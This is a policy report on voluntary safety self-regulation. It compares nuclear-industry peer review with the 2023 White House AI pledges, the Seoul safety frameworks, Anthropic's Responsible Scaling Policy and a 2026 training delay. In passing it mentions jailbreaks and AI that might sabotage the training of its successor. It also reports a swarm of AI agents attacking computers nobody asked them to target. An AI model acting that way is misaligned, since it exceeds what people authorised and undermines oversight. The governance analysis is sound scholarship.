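For more than two years INPO had left the next step to the chief executive, who had the power to act but did not believe he needed to. The link to insurance did not visibly help. NEIL had arranged in 1984 to receive INPO's reports on the company's plants, but Pate's chronology mentions no action by the insurer before the shutdown. The company changed course because an order stopped it from selling the plant's electricity and its board then came under pressure. INPO contributed by continuing to insist that the trouble lay at headquarters, which made it harder for the company to get the plant running again by dismissing a few people.

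### The conditions that differed

King and Lenox draw on Rees's work to compare the chemical and nuclear programmes, and conclude that a voluntary scheme probably needs sanctions from "informed outsiders". Outsiders have less reason than competing companies to use penalties to hurt a rival, but they must be able to find out what each company is doing.

| Condition | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO |
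|---|---|---|
| Shared reputation | Strong after Bhopal | Strong after Three Mile Island |
| Inspection | Members assessed themselves | INPO's teams visited every plant |
| Sanctions | Expulsion, which the association never used | Poor ratings, insurance terms, a report to the NRC |
| State power behind the scheme | Little | A regulator that could close a plant |
| Competition between members | Normal | Limited by regulation |
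| Number of members | About 180 | A few dozen at most |

Firms in both industries shared a reputation, so that cannot explain the different results. A shared reputation can even work against safety. Trout recounts that when the owner of Three Mile Island sued the plant's manufacturer, embarrassing facts about both companies began to emerge, and other plant owners pressed the two to settle out of court.

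This comparison is limited because it covers only two companies and two industries. The conditions also took effect together at INPO, so nobody can say how much each contributed. But Peach Bottom is good evidence that ratings and peer pressure were not enough, even when backed by thorough inspections.

### Which conditions AI companies meet

Several authors think AI developers could build something similar. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) use the examples of aviation and nuclear power to argue that industry bodies can apply companies' own expertise to emerging risks. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines.

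AI developers clearly meet one condition, because there are few at the frontier and they can watch each other more easily. They may also meet a second, a shared reputation, since Trout expects that an "AI Three Mile Island" would expose all of them to public anger and regulation. He adds that competitors would bear most of the consequences of a careless developer's accident, which is the collective action problem again.

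The other conditions are mostly missing in AI. Developers compete hard, whereas regulation shielded the nuclear utilities from much of the pressure of competition. Trout sees the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, as an early form of an INPO, but thinks it has a very long way to go and faces obstacles in antitrust law and distrust between rivals. Outsiders have scored how well AI firms kept their pledges, and the 2026 White House accord relies on auditors and board committees. Peach Bottom is a reason to ask whom any such assessor can turn to when a chief executive ignores it.

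Trout proposes compulsory insurance for catastrophic risks, ideally through a mutual that the developers own and that would inspect them. He works for a company that insures AI, though it did not fund the research. By his own account, a 1975 law already made nuclear operators share the cost of a major accident, but they paid only afterwards, and they did not start to police one another until Three Mile Island. Trout concludes that operators needed to pay premiums in advance to have a reason to act sooner. But it may have taken a disaster to make them act, in which case AI companies may not act early either.

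Critics also object to the nuclear analogy itself. *Catastrophic Liability* reports their argument that nuclear weapons involve central control, physical limits and distinct catastrophic events, which AI lacks, and replies that civilian power plants are a better comparison. That reply only partly meets the objection, because a reactor stays in one place and inspectors can watch people run it, while a developer may change its model between inspections. An Oil & Gas Journal article on copying INPO for offshore drilling listed further obstacles: a fragmented industry, varied technology with more than one right way to do the job, antitrust law and trade secrets. Except perhaps for fragmentation, these obstacles apply to AI at least as much as to oil. Claims Journal reported that the co-chairman of the oil spill commission wanted any such body for drilling to supplement strong federal regulation.

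INPO now deals with companies that more closely resemble AI developers. Camacho reports that only one of the nine start-ups in a federal programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers by April 2026. An adviser to Aalo Atomics, one of the nine, said it was too early to commit without knowing how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors. Meanwhile, the NRC's chairman was defending a plan for fewer inspections by arguing that the industry's own safety culture was robust. One newcomer, TerraPower, became a full member of INPO in July, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026).

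## The 2023 White House commitments and how firms kept them

In July 2023 the Biden White House secured eight promises about AI from seven American companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI made almost the same promises that September, and Apple joined them in July 2024. These were *voluntary commitments*, public promises that no law requires and no authority can enforce as such. Nobody required the AI companies to report on whether they had kept their promises, whereas Responsible Care's members had to grade themselves once a year.

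The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out the eight commitments:

1. *Red-teaming*: have staff and outside experts try to make a model misbehave, and look for dangers such as help with weapons, hacking and self-replication.
2. *Information sharing*: work towards telling other companies and governments about risks and about attempts to get round safeguards.
3. *Weight security*: protect the weights of unreleased models, the learned numbers that a thief would need to run a copy.
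4. *Third-party reporting*: reward outsiders who find and report flaws.
5. *Watermarking*: develop ways for users to tell whether AI made a recording or picture.
6. *Public reporting*: publish each major new model's abilities, limits, suitable uses and test results.
7. *Research on societal risks*: give priority to problems such as bias and loss of privacy.
8. *Society's greatest challenges*: build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

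Most of these commitments are early actions. The last is closer to a business plan, since a company that hopes to sell medical AI would build it without having made the commitment.

The commitments that mentioned particular models covered only future ones. The July text limited these to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, so a company behind the leaders could release a new model without testing it under the pledge. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the September text, changed the comparison to the company's own best model. It also softened the red-teaming promise, because companies had to consider the listed dangers only "where relevant" to the model's capabilities and use.

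### Why promises came before rules

The White House wanted to act quickly but had little power to do more than seek commitments from companies. Its chief of staff, Jeff Zients, told Axios (2023) that the government had learned from social media that it had "to move fast", but that it would need legislation for the authority to hold companies accountable. Congress was not close to passing any. Legislators were still gathering information, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *AI Leaders Commit to White House Supported Guidelines*.

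Leaving the first step to the companies was reasonable because they knew the most about their models, could act at once, and had agreed to do so. The White House also said the arrangement was temporary, calling the commitments "an important bridge to government action" in September.

The companies intended to keep their promises until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The text set no end date and did not say what would happen if Congress never passed such regulations. The promises might even have made a law less likely. Morrison Foerster's lawyers suggested that Congress might feel less urgency if companies were already behaving well. Axios' *Capitol Hill eyes AI commitments skeptically* (2023) described voluntary commitments as a tactic technology companies had long used to head off legislation, but added that most AI companies now thought some regulation inevitable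 and wanted to influence it. Emily Bender, a linguist and critic of the industry, told Tech Brew (2023) that the White House may have felt stymied by a split Congress and wanted to appear to be doing something.

In October 2023, Biden issued an executive order that built on the commitments, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). The government later rescinded the order but did not undo the commitments.

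In their news report on the July announcement, O'Brien and Miller pointed out that some commitments called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

### Scoring the 16 companies

The first comprehensive check came two years later in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, where Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored every signatory. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own words. One indicator is whether the company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned a point if its own public documents showed that it met the indicator. It got zero if the documents were inadequate or the researchers found none.

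They used only what companies had published by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analyses. They judged each company on its flagship model at that date, such as OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the scores describe practice around models that newer ones have since replaced.

Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest. Wang and colleagues call this agreement substantial, though two people choosing at random between two scores would agree about half the time. The researchers attributed much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording in the commitments.

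The average score was 52% in Wang and colleagues' published abstract and 53% in another version of the paper. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off, while the others had signed more than 15 months before it.

| Commitment | Average score | Companies at zero |
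|---|---|---|
| Watermarking | 92% | 1 |
| Public reporting | 64% | 0 |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | 0 |
| Information sharing | 53% | 0 |
| Red-teaming | 35% | 6 |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | 5 |
| Third-party reporting | 34% | 8 |
| Weight security | 17% | 11 |

The figure for weight security counts Palantir as zero. In their detailed results, Wang and colleagues instead give Palantir full marks by default because they do not believe it develops frontier models, which raises the average to 23% and leaves ten companies at zero. The average is low either way, and only Anthropic showed that it had a programme to detect insider threats.

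The watermarking score is inflated for a similar reason. Eight of the companies received full marks automatically because they did not make models that produce sound or images. Removing those marks would change the average across all the commitments only slightly, to about 50%, but it would matter more for a weak performer such as Scale AI, whose score would fall from 40% in the detailed results to 31%.

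Companies did best where publishing was in their interest. All 16 described what their models could do, which also helps to promote them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they regularly gave the government non-public safety information, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, examine their models before and after release. The other 14 had no visible arrangement for supplying such information, which a government may need to write rules.

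Members of the Frontier Model Forum scored an average of 74%, compared with 41% for other companies. Membership itself earned a company two of the 30 points, which explains at most 7 of the 33 percentage points in the gap. The rest may reflect the members' greater resources or longer involvement in safety work.

### From wording to score

Whether a company kept the commitment on third-party reporting depends largely on how the commitment is interpreted. Companies promised to set up "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" for people who report weaknesses in their AI systems, "or to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs", which pay for reports of flaws.

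Wang and colleagues made each option a separate indicator, although the word "or" gives a company a choice. Google earned one point for extending its existing bounty programme to attacks on generative AI but missed the other because it had not set up a new programme, so it scored 50%. On a plain reading of the sentence, Google had done everything it promised. If either option had earned full marks, eight companies would have scored 100% and the average would have been 50% instead of 34%.

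A perfect score would not have meant much either. A year after the first signatures, *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, an article on the news site Transformer, quoted Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI companies' safety efforts. He said the bounty programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta technically met the commitment but excluded important problems such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. He said the wording was so vague that a bounty excluding many of a model's flaws "arguably complies".

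Stein-Perlman said OpenAI had failed to keep the promise because its bug bounty excluded problems with its models. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks because, by their account, it had expanded the bounty to include such problems. OpenAI may have changed its programme between the two assessments, or the assessors may have read the same terms differently.

Even the companies that scored zero have a defence. Apple pays people who find flaws in the cloud system that processes some of its AI requests, but Wang and colleagues decided that this did not count as a bounty for AI. A company could also argue that the promise covered only systems "within scope" and that, under the September wording, the duty had not yet begun if it had released nothing more powerful than its previous best model. It is therefore hard to say that any of the 16 clearly broke the promise, and nobody was responsible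 for deciding whether they had.

Public reporting comes closest to being an exception, because companies promised to include the results of adversarial testing in their public reports, and testing privately would not keep that promise. Wang and colleagues found such results from only five of the 16 companies. Google, Amazon and Apple described their testing without giving the results. Companies could still argue about which models the commitment covered.

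### Disclosure is not the same as safety

For most of the other commitments, a company may have done more than it published. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and accept that fully describing the defences around a model's weights could help someone steal them. A score of 17% on weight security therefore shows that outsiders have little evidence of good security, but not that the security is bad.

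The scores can be too generous as well. OpenAI earned full marks for red-teaming, partly because of the report it published with o1. Transformer cites a 2024 Washington Post article that said OpenAI had rushed the internal tests of an earlier model, GPT-4o, into one week. "We basically failed at the process," a whistleblower told the newspaper. Wang and colleagues excluded press reports from their scoring, so this could not affect OpenAI's score. It is also unclear whether rushing the tests would have broken the promise, which set no minimum amount of testing.

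They answer the objection about private compliance by pointing out that the companies made these promises in public, partly to earn the public's trust. If a company keeps its compliance to itself, nobody can hold it to account. This is a good argument, since a forum in Bovens's sense cannot question conduct it cannot see. They add that each indicator on weight security was met by at least one company, so the others could probably say more without giving much away. They suggest that signatories to any future pledge publish a report six months later explaining what they did about each promise and what they would have done anyway.

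The scores cannot show whether the pledge changed anything. Unlike King and Lenox, Wang and colleagues had no comparison group, and they scored the signatories only once. Their automated search covered actions since the beginning of 2023, six months before anyone had signed. Salesforce earned its point on protecting children for its role in a task force, and the source for this dates from 2019, four years before the company signed. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better.

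### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced a promise that outsiders could check more easily. Sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East agreed to publish a *safety framework*, a written policy on which model capabilities call for which safeguards, and who decides. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in the policy database AGORA, gave them until the next AI summit, which France hosted in February 2025. Each company was to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable and explain how it would keep the risk below that level. If safeguards could not do this, the company would not develop or deploy the model.

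Four more companies signed later, which made 20. Soon after the deadline, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, showed how they had done:

| Result | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI (a draft) |
| Published something narrower | IBM (a summary of its existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on its devices) |
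| Published nothing | 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

Of the original 16 companies, ten had published a framework. The Seoul text contained no penalty for missing the deadline, and the companies that missed it did not publish frameworks soon afterward. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) still listed twelve frameworks, from the same twelve companies.

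Not every published framework included everything the companies had promised. METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Only six did all three: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. METR recorded whether each element was present but did not test whether the company followed it. The Seoul text also lets companies change their approach if they publicly explain why, so a promise to stop, such as Anthropic's promise to pause, is less firm than it sounds.

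Firms may also fail to keep commitments that have a deadline and a named recipient. At the Bletchley summit in 2023, four leading developers agreed to let the British government test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report that, as of late April 2024, three of the four had not yet given the government's AI Safety Institute the promised access. When Computer Weekly asked the responsible department when it would push for mandatory commitments, the department replied that the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves".

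### The case for pledges

Supporters of the White House commitments said from the start that they were better than nothing, which was the realistic alternative. Several people told Transformer that pledges are faster and more flexible than legislation, and that they let policymakers see how possible rules work in practice. Flexibility is useful when nobody yet knows what good testing looks like. A law passed in 2023 might have required test methods that were soon out of date.

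Nonnecke (2023), in *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer*, also made a legal case for the commitments. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, can act against companies that deceive the public, and the promised tests and reports would give it evidence. Voluntary disclosure also avoids a constitutional problem. A federal court struck down a Maryland law that made online platforms publish information about political advertisements, ruling that it compelled speech, and companies could use the same argument against a law that forced them to open up their AI models. Nonnecke conceded that companies have a financial interest in writing flattering reports.

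Her argument about deception works best when the promise is precise. Signatories promised, for example, to "empower" their safety teams, and it would be hard to prove that a company had lied about that. It would be easier if the company had said it would publish certain test results and then did not. The vague wording helped the White House collect 16 signatures, but it also made the promises harder to use afterwards.

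Pledges have remained important because comprehensive rules have been slow to arrive. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI, from oversight of sentencing software to the European Union's AI Act. It describes frontier developers' voluntary commitments as the weakest design of the six, but also as the one operating for the most capable systems. Rost says these are his own judgements, but the White House and Seoul texts support the first, since neither provides for an enforcer. The 2026 White House accord, a later pledge, is meant to supply some of the missing checks.

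The strongest evidence that pledges are useful is that legislators have reused them. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, other companies promised in Seoul to write their own, and California then made frameworks compulsory for large frontier developers. METR's comparison shows that the California law requires these developers to comply with their frameworks as well as write and publish them.

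## Anthropic's promise to pause and its 2026 training delay

In the White House and Seoul pledges, companies did not specify what would make them stop. Two months after signing the White House pledge, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, set a fairly exact condition. In version 1.0 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to pause the training of more capable models, or delay their release, whenever its safeguards fell behind the models' abilities. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company called this promise "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy. Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026, but it delayed training a model that November.

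### How the pause would have worked

Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modeled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It put Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2 because it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was too unreliable to help an attacker much. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it passed half of a set of tasks testing whether it could copy itself and operate without people. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

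Each level had two sets of safeguards. Containment measures, mainly security against theft of the model's weights, had to be ready before Anthropic trained a model at that level, since a stolen model could do harm even if the company never released it. Deployment measures had to be ready before anyone used the model, including Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could deploy a level 3 model, for example, only if leading experts spent dozens of hours on each dangerous topic trying to get serious help from it and failed.

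Anthropic's promise to pause depended on noticing the danger in time. The company promised to test a model each time its *effective compute* (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods) grew fourfold, and at least every three months. It also aimed to make the tests trigger early, when a model would still need about six times more effective compute to become dangerous. Suppose a test triggers at an effective compute of $T$, so that the danger begins at about $6T$. In the worst case, Anthropic tests the model just below $T$, finds nothing, and tests again just below $4T$. The model would then still need about $6T/4T = 1.5$ times as much effective compute to become dangerous.

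If a test triggered, Anthropic would take these steps:

1. If the containment measures for the next level were ready, switch them on and continue training.
2. If they were not, pause training and investigate whether the test had been too cautious.
3. If it had been, write new tests, amend the policy and continue.
4. If the model really was close to the next level, keep training paused until the company had defined that level and put its containment measures in place.
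5. If the model had already passed the threshold, lock down its weights and call together the chief executive, the head of security and others to decide whether to delete them.

A staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer had to make sure the company followed the policy. The officer reported every quarter to the board of directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees Anthropic set up to choose some of its directors. The board had to approve changes to the policy after consulting the Trust. A pause was most likely to end with a ruling that a test had been too cautious. Anthropic did not say who would make that ruling, although the board would have had to approve the policy change that followed.

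Outsiders could read the test results Anthropic published after releasing a model, but they could not order a pause and had little way to tell whether the company had skipped one.

In a log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) records lapses it found in its own compliance in October 2024. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. In one area the tests had not been designed to establish the sixfold margin, because Anthropic could not predict it confidently with its methods. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk and extended the testing interval from three months to six, arguing that the shorter deadline led to rushed work. It may well be right, but the same company set the deadline, missed it, decided that this was harmless and then relaxed it.

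The policy also had exceptions. From the start, Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that the second version had a much broader exception. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards.

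The policy led to early action at least once. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on its level 3 safeguards, including filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, without being sure that its models had crossed the threshold that required them. That month it also narrowed the level 3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders.

### Version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals' actions from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It lists both for four kinds of capability.

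| What the AI can do | What Anthropic will do alone | What it recommends to every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as its level 3 ones | Make a strong argument that neither users nor thieves of the model become much likelier to cause a catastrophe |
| Help expert teams make new weapons far deadlier than COVID-19 | Extend protections of that strength to more uses, and advise policymakers | Make the same argument to a higher standard, probably with security against most state attackers |
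| Sabotage important work, such as the training of its successor | Describe its models' abilities and behaviour, and how it monitors them | Make a strong argument that the AI will not do this |
| Fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one | Run ambitious security projects, log all critical development work, and publish the findings with outside review | Make a strong argument that covers users, malicious staff and the AI itself |

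Anthropic expects, but does not guarantee, that it will meet the industry standard in the first and third rows. The separation between its own plans and its advice to everyone matters most for new weapons and automated research, where its plans fall short of that advice.

Anthropic no longer promises to pause whenever its safeguards are not ready, but two narrower promises to delay remain. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that the model is safe. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make that argument and it can't yet do so. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. The first may seldom arise, since its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that American developers are rarely more than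 a few months apart. In April the company clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit, though it had never needed a policy to do so.

### Three reasons for dropping it

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. One was that the tests had proved much harder to interpret than it expected. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing was not good evidence that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials end. Anthropic had the same trouble with tests of its models' ability to do AI research. That February it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet replace an entry-level researcher, but conceded that this judgement was more subjective than it would like.

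Ambiguous test results are an odd reason to give up a pause. When Anthropic was unsure in 2025, it added the safeguards anyway, and it could have kept doing so. Ambiguity did more to weaken its hope that a crossed threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, because they are unlikely to accept costly restrictions based on a test that the company running it calls inconclusive. Ambiguity also makes wishful thinking easier. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic argued the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, since doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

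Another reason was politics. Anthropic had hoped that by the time models became very dangerous, governments would see the danger and help. But it was relying on governments that had not agreed to do this, and by 2026 Washington was prioritizing competitiveness and growth. Williams and Freund replied in March that if Anthropic thinks only regulation can solve the problem, it should push harder for it, which was a fair criticism at the time. In June, Amodei called for mandatory tests for risks such as biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In an essay that month, he also conceded that the milder measures Anthropic had supported, such as transparency laws, were "not enough".

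The last reason was that no company could build some of the safeguards alone. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which found that security able to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. This is convincing as a claim about security, but Anthropic had promised to pause in exactly this situation, when a developer cannot build the required safeguards. The difficulty of building them might have made a pause long, but it is not a reason to avoid starting one.

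Anthropic cites the collective action problem as a reason for not pausing, and adds that if it fell behind, it would lose its ability to do safety research. The argument holds only if Anthropic is more careful than the companies that would overtake it, and if its research is worth more than the example it would set by stopping. Williams and Freund accept that the collective action problem is real, but they think a pause would have been a credible warning and might have spurred others to solve it. Nobody knows whether it would have, because Anthropic changed the policy before reaching the levels at which it expected trouble.

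### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Some people complained that Anthropic had made the promise sound firmer than it was, and Williams and Freund agree that the company failed to correct that impression. In May 2025 the opening sentence of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, while the exception for competitors was in a footnote.

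Williams and Freund nevertheless came to accept the change, though they at first reacted negatively. In their view, Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and later used the exception, or dropped it openly. They prefer the last option, partly because the exception would have tempted the company to understate how much risk its models added. They had also doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They stress that the change did not weaken any safeguard already in place.

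Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause before keeping it became difficult, which probably doesn't count as breaking it. There is no sign that the company trained a model when its policy required it to stop, and it had always reserved the right to amend the policy. But the difference is small for anyone who had relied on the promise, such as a legislator who thought a law could wait because at least one developer had agreed to stop. Williams and Freund also worry that companies that copied Anthropic's framework will copy the withdrawal without the new reporting that came with it.

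### Roadmaps, risk reports and outside review

Anthropic promised more openness in place of the pause. It now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it says are not "hard commitments", and grades its own progress. One goal was to launch ambitious research projects on security. By April it had launched them and replaced the goal with more detailed ones. This is progress, but starting a project doesn't by itself make a model harder to steal.

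Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months. The reports cover its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk, and must explain why Anthropic believes the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report and any training or release plans that follow from it. If the case for approval depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk from other companies' models, the board and the Trust must approve the report too. Staff with regular clearance can read the unredacted report and can report suspected breaches anonymously.

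Outside review is compulsory only if a report covers a model able to double the pace of AI progress (the last row of the table) and Anthropic has redacted the report so heavily that readers cannot judge its conclusions. The reviewer must have no financial stake in the company. It receives the report within a week of the board and is asked to publish its comments within 30 days, so they may arrive after the decision. In April, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request a review and to approve the choice of reviewer. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, kept the same arrangement of roadmap, reports and review.

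Anthropic also invited researchers from METR, the nonprofit that compared companies' safety frameworks, to review internal data and interview staff. METR, then called ARC Evals, had advised Anthropic on the 2023 policy. In the autumn of 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The researchers believed that much of the speed-up came from the help of AI. A doubling in the rate of progress can make outside review compulsory, but Anthropic measures that doubling against progress from 2018 to 2024, not against the previous year.

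METR's estimate is a good argument for giving outsiders access to internal data, because the public could not have made it without that data. It also suggests that Anthropic has less time to prepare safeguards before its models reach each new level of capability.

### Embedded evaluators

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers had to improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI had been speeding up AI research since roughly that summer. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers nobody had asked them to attack, and he thought a more capable swarm could cause a catastrophe within 6 to 12 months. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones available then. By 2026, he wrote, an extra year or two of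 work on the current models could greatly reduce the risk.

Employees of frontier developers had made a similar request before him. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 of them signed an open letter in the summer of 2026 asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI development.

Amodei proposed three steps: placing outside evaluators inside every frontier developer, setting common standards and speed limits among companies in democracies, and attempting to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed itself only to the first. These *embedded evaluators* would have access like an employee's. They would check that the company did what it said, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. By November Anthropic had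 begun working with some evaluators, and a White House accord had recommended similar steps to other companies.

Peach Bottom supports embedding evaluators, since engineers who were at the plant every night found what visiting inspectors had missed. But the engineers got results only by going to a regulator that could close the plant. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026) objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator at Anthropic can embarrass the company but has no comparable authority to turn to.

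In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should police itself at all. He grants that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning it. He complains that Amodei was very concerned about the risks, but not enough to postpone his company's stock market listing.

According to Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI*, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had all publicly backed Amodei by the evening of the day the essay appeared. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips they all need, had dissented two days earlier. Companies can easily endorse a slowdown when no one has settled how much each must give up.

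### The November delay and its effect

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed *pretraining* of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. He wanted the time to protect the model's weights and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as people intend. No incident prompted the decision, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

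These were early actions in the full sense, since nothing had gone wrong and no rule required them. They differ from the 2023 promise in what determines when to stop and restart. Under the old policy, a test result would have triggered the pause, and completed safeguards would have ended it. In 2026 Anthropic's leaders chose when to act, and the delay will continue if the company is not satisfied with its progress by January, ABC News reports. Its shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Investors evidently did not panic, though one day's price is not enough to show what they thought of the delay.

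The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated how long the measures would delay dangerous capabilities. Its researchers use a computer model of how AI speeds up AI research to compare when certain capabilities arrive with and without a given restriction. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate.

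The six-week delay sets Anthropic's research back by only a few days because the company postponed one training run while its other research continued. Its staff still have the help of existing models and lose only the extra help the new model would have given them. If, for illustration, the new model would have made research 6% faster, going without it for 42 days would set research back by 6% of 42 days' progress, or about two and a half days.

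The 14-day wait has a larger effect if Anthropic keeps it up, because the lost time adds up from one model to the next. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same computer model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability.

| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
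| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all office work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

All five figures depend on one model of a process that nobody has yet seen from start to finish, so the two sets of estimates do not confirm each other. Lifland describes some of his results as medians of wide distributions. Still, an estimate of 2 or 3 days would have to be far off for the true figure to be the year or two that Amodei had hoped for in September. Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not gain that much time.

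Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because rival American developers are so close behind. He and Lifland can both be right, since six weeks may be a large part of one company's lead but a tiny part of the time people need to make AI safe. This is why companies find it so hard to slow down alone. The estimates also measure only how much later capabilities arrive. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its next model harder to steal, the delay is useful even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as they would have without it.

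### Five principles for a law

In the essay that announced the delay, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law for all frontier developers, based on five principles:

1. *Risk assessment*: companies assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. *Testing and auditing*: government agencies, or organisations that they license, test every frontier model.
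3. *Embedded evaluators*: every frontier developer must admit them.
4. *A speed limit*: companies wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. An agency could lengthen the wait.
5. *Pacing*: the government blocks the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

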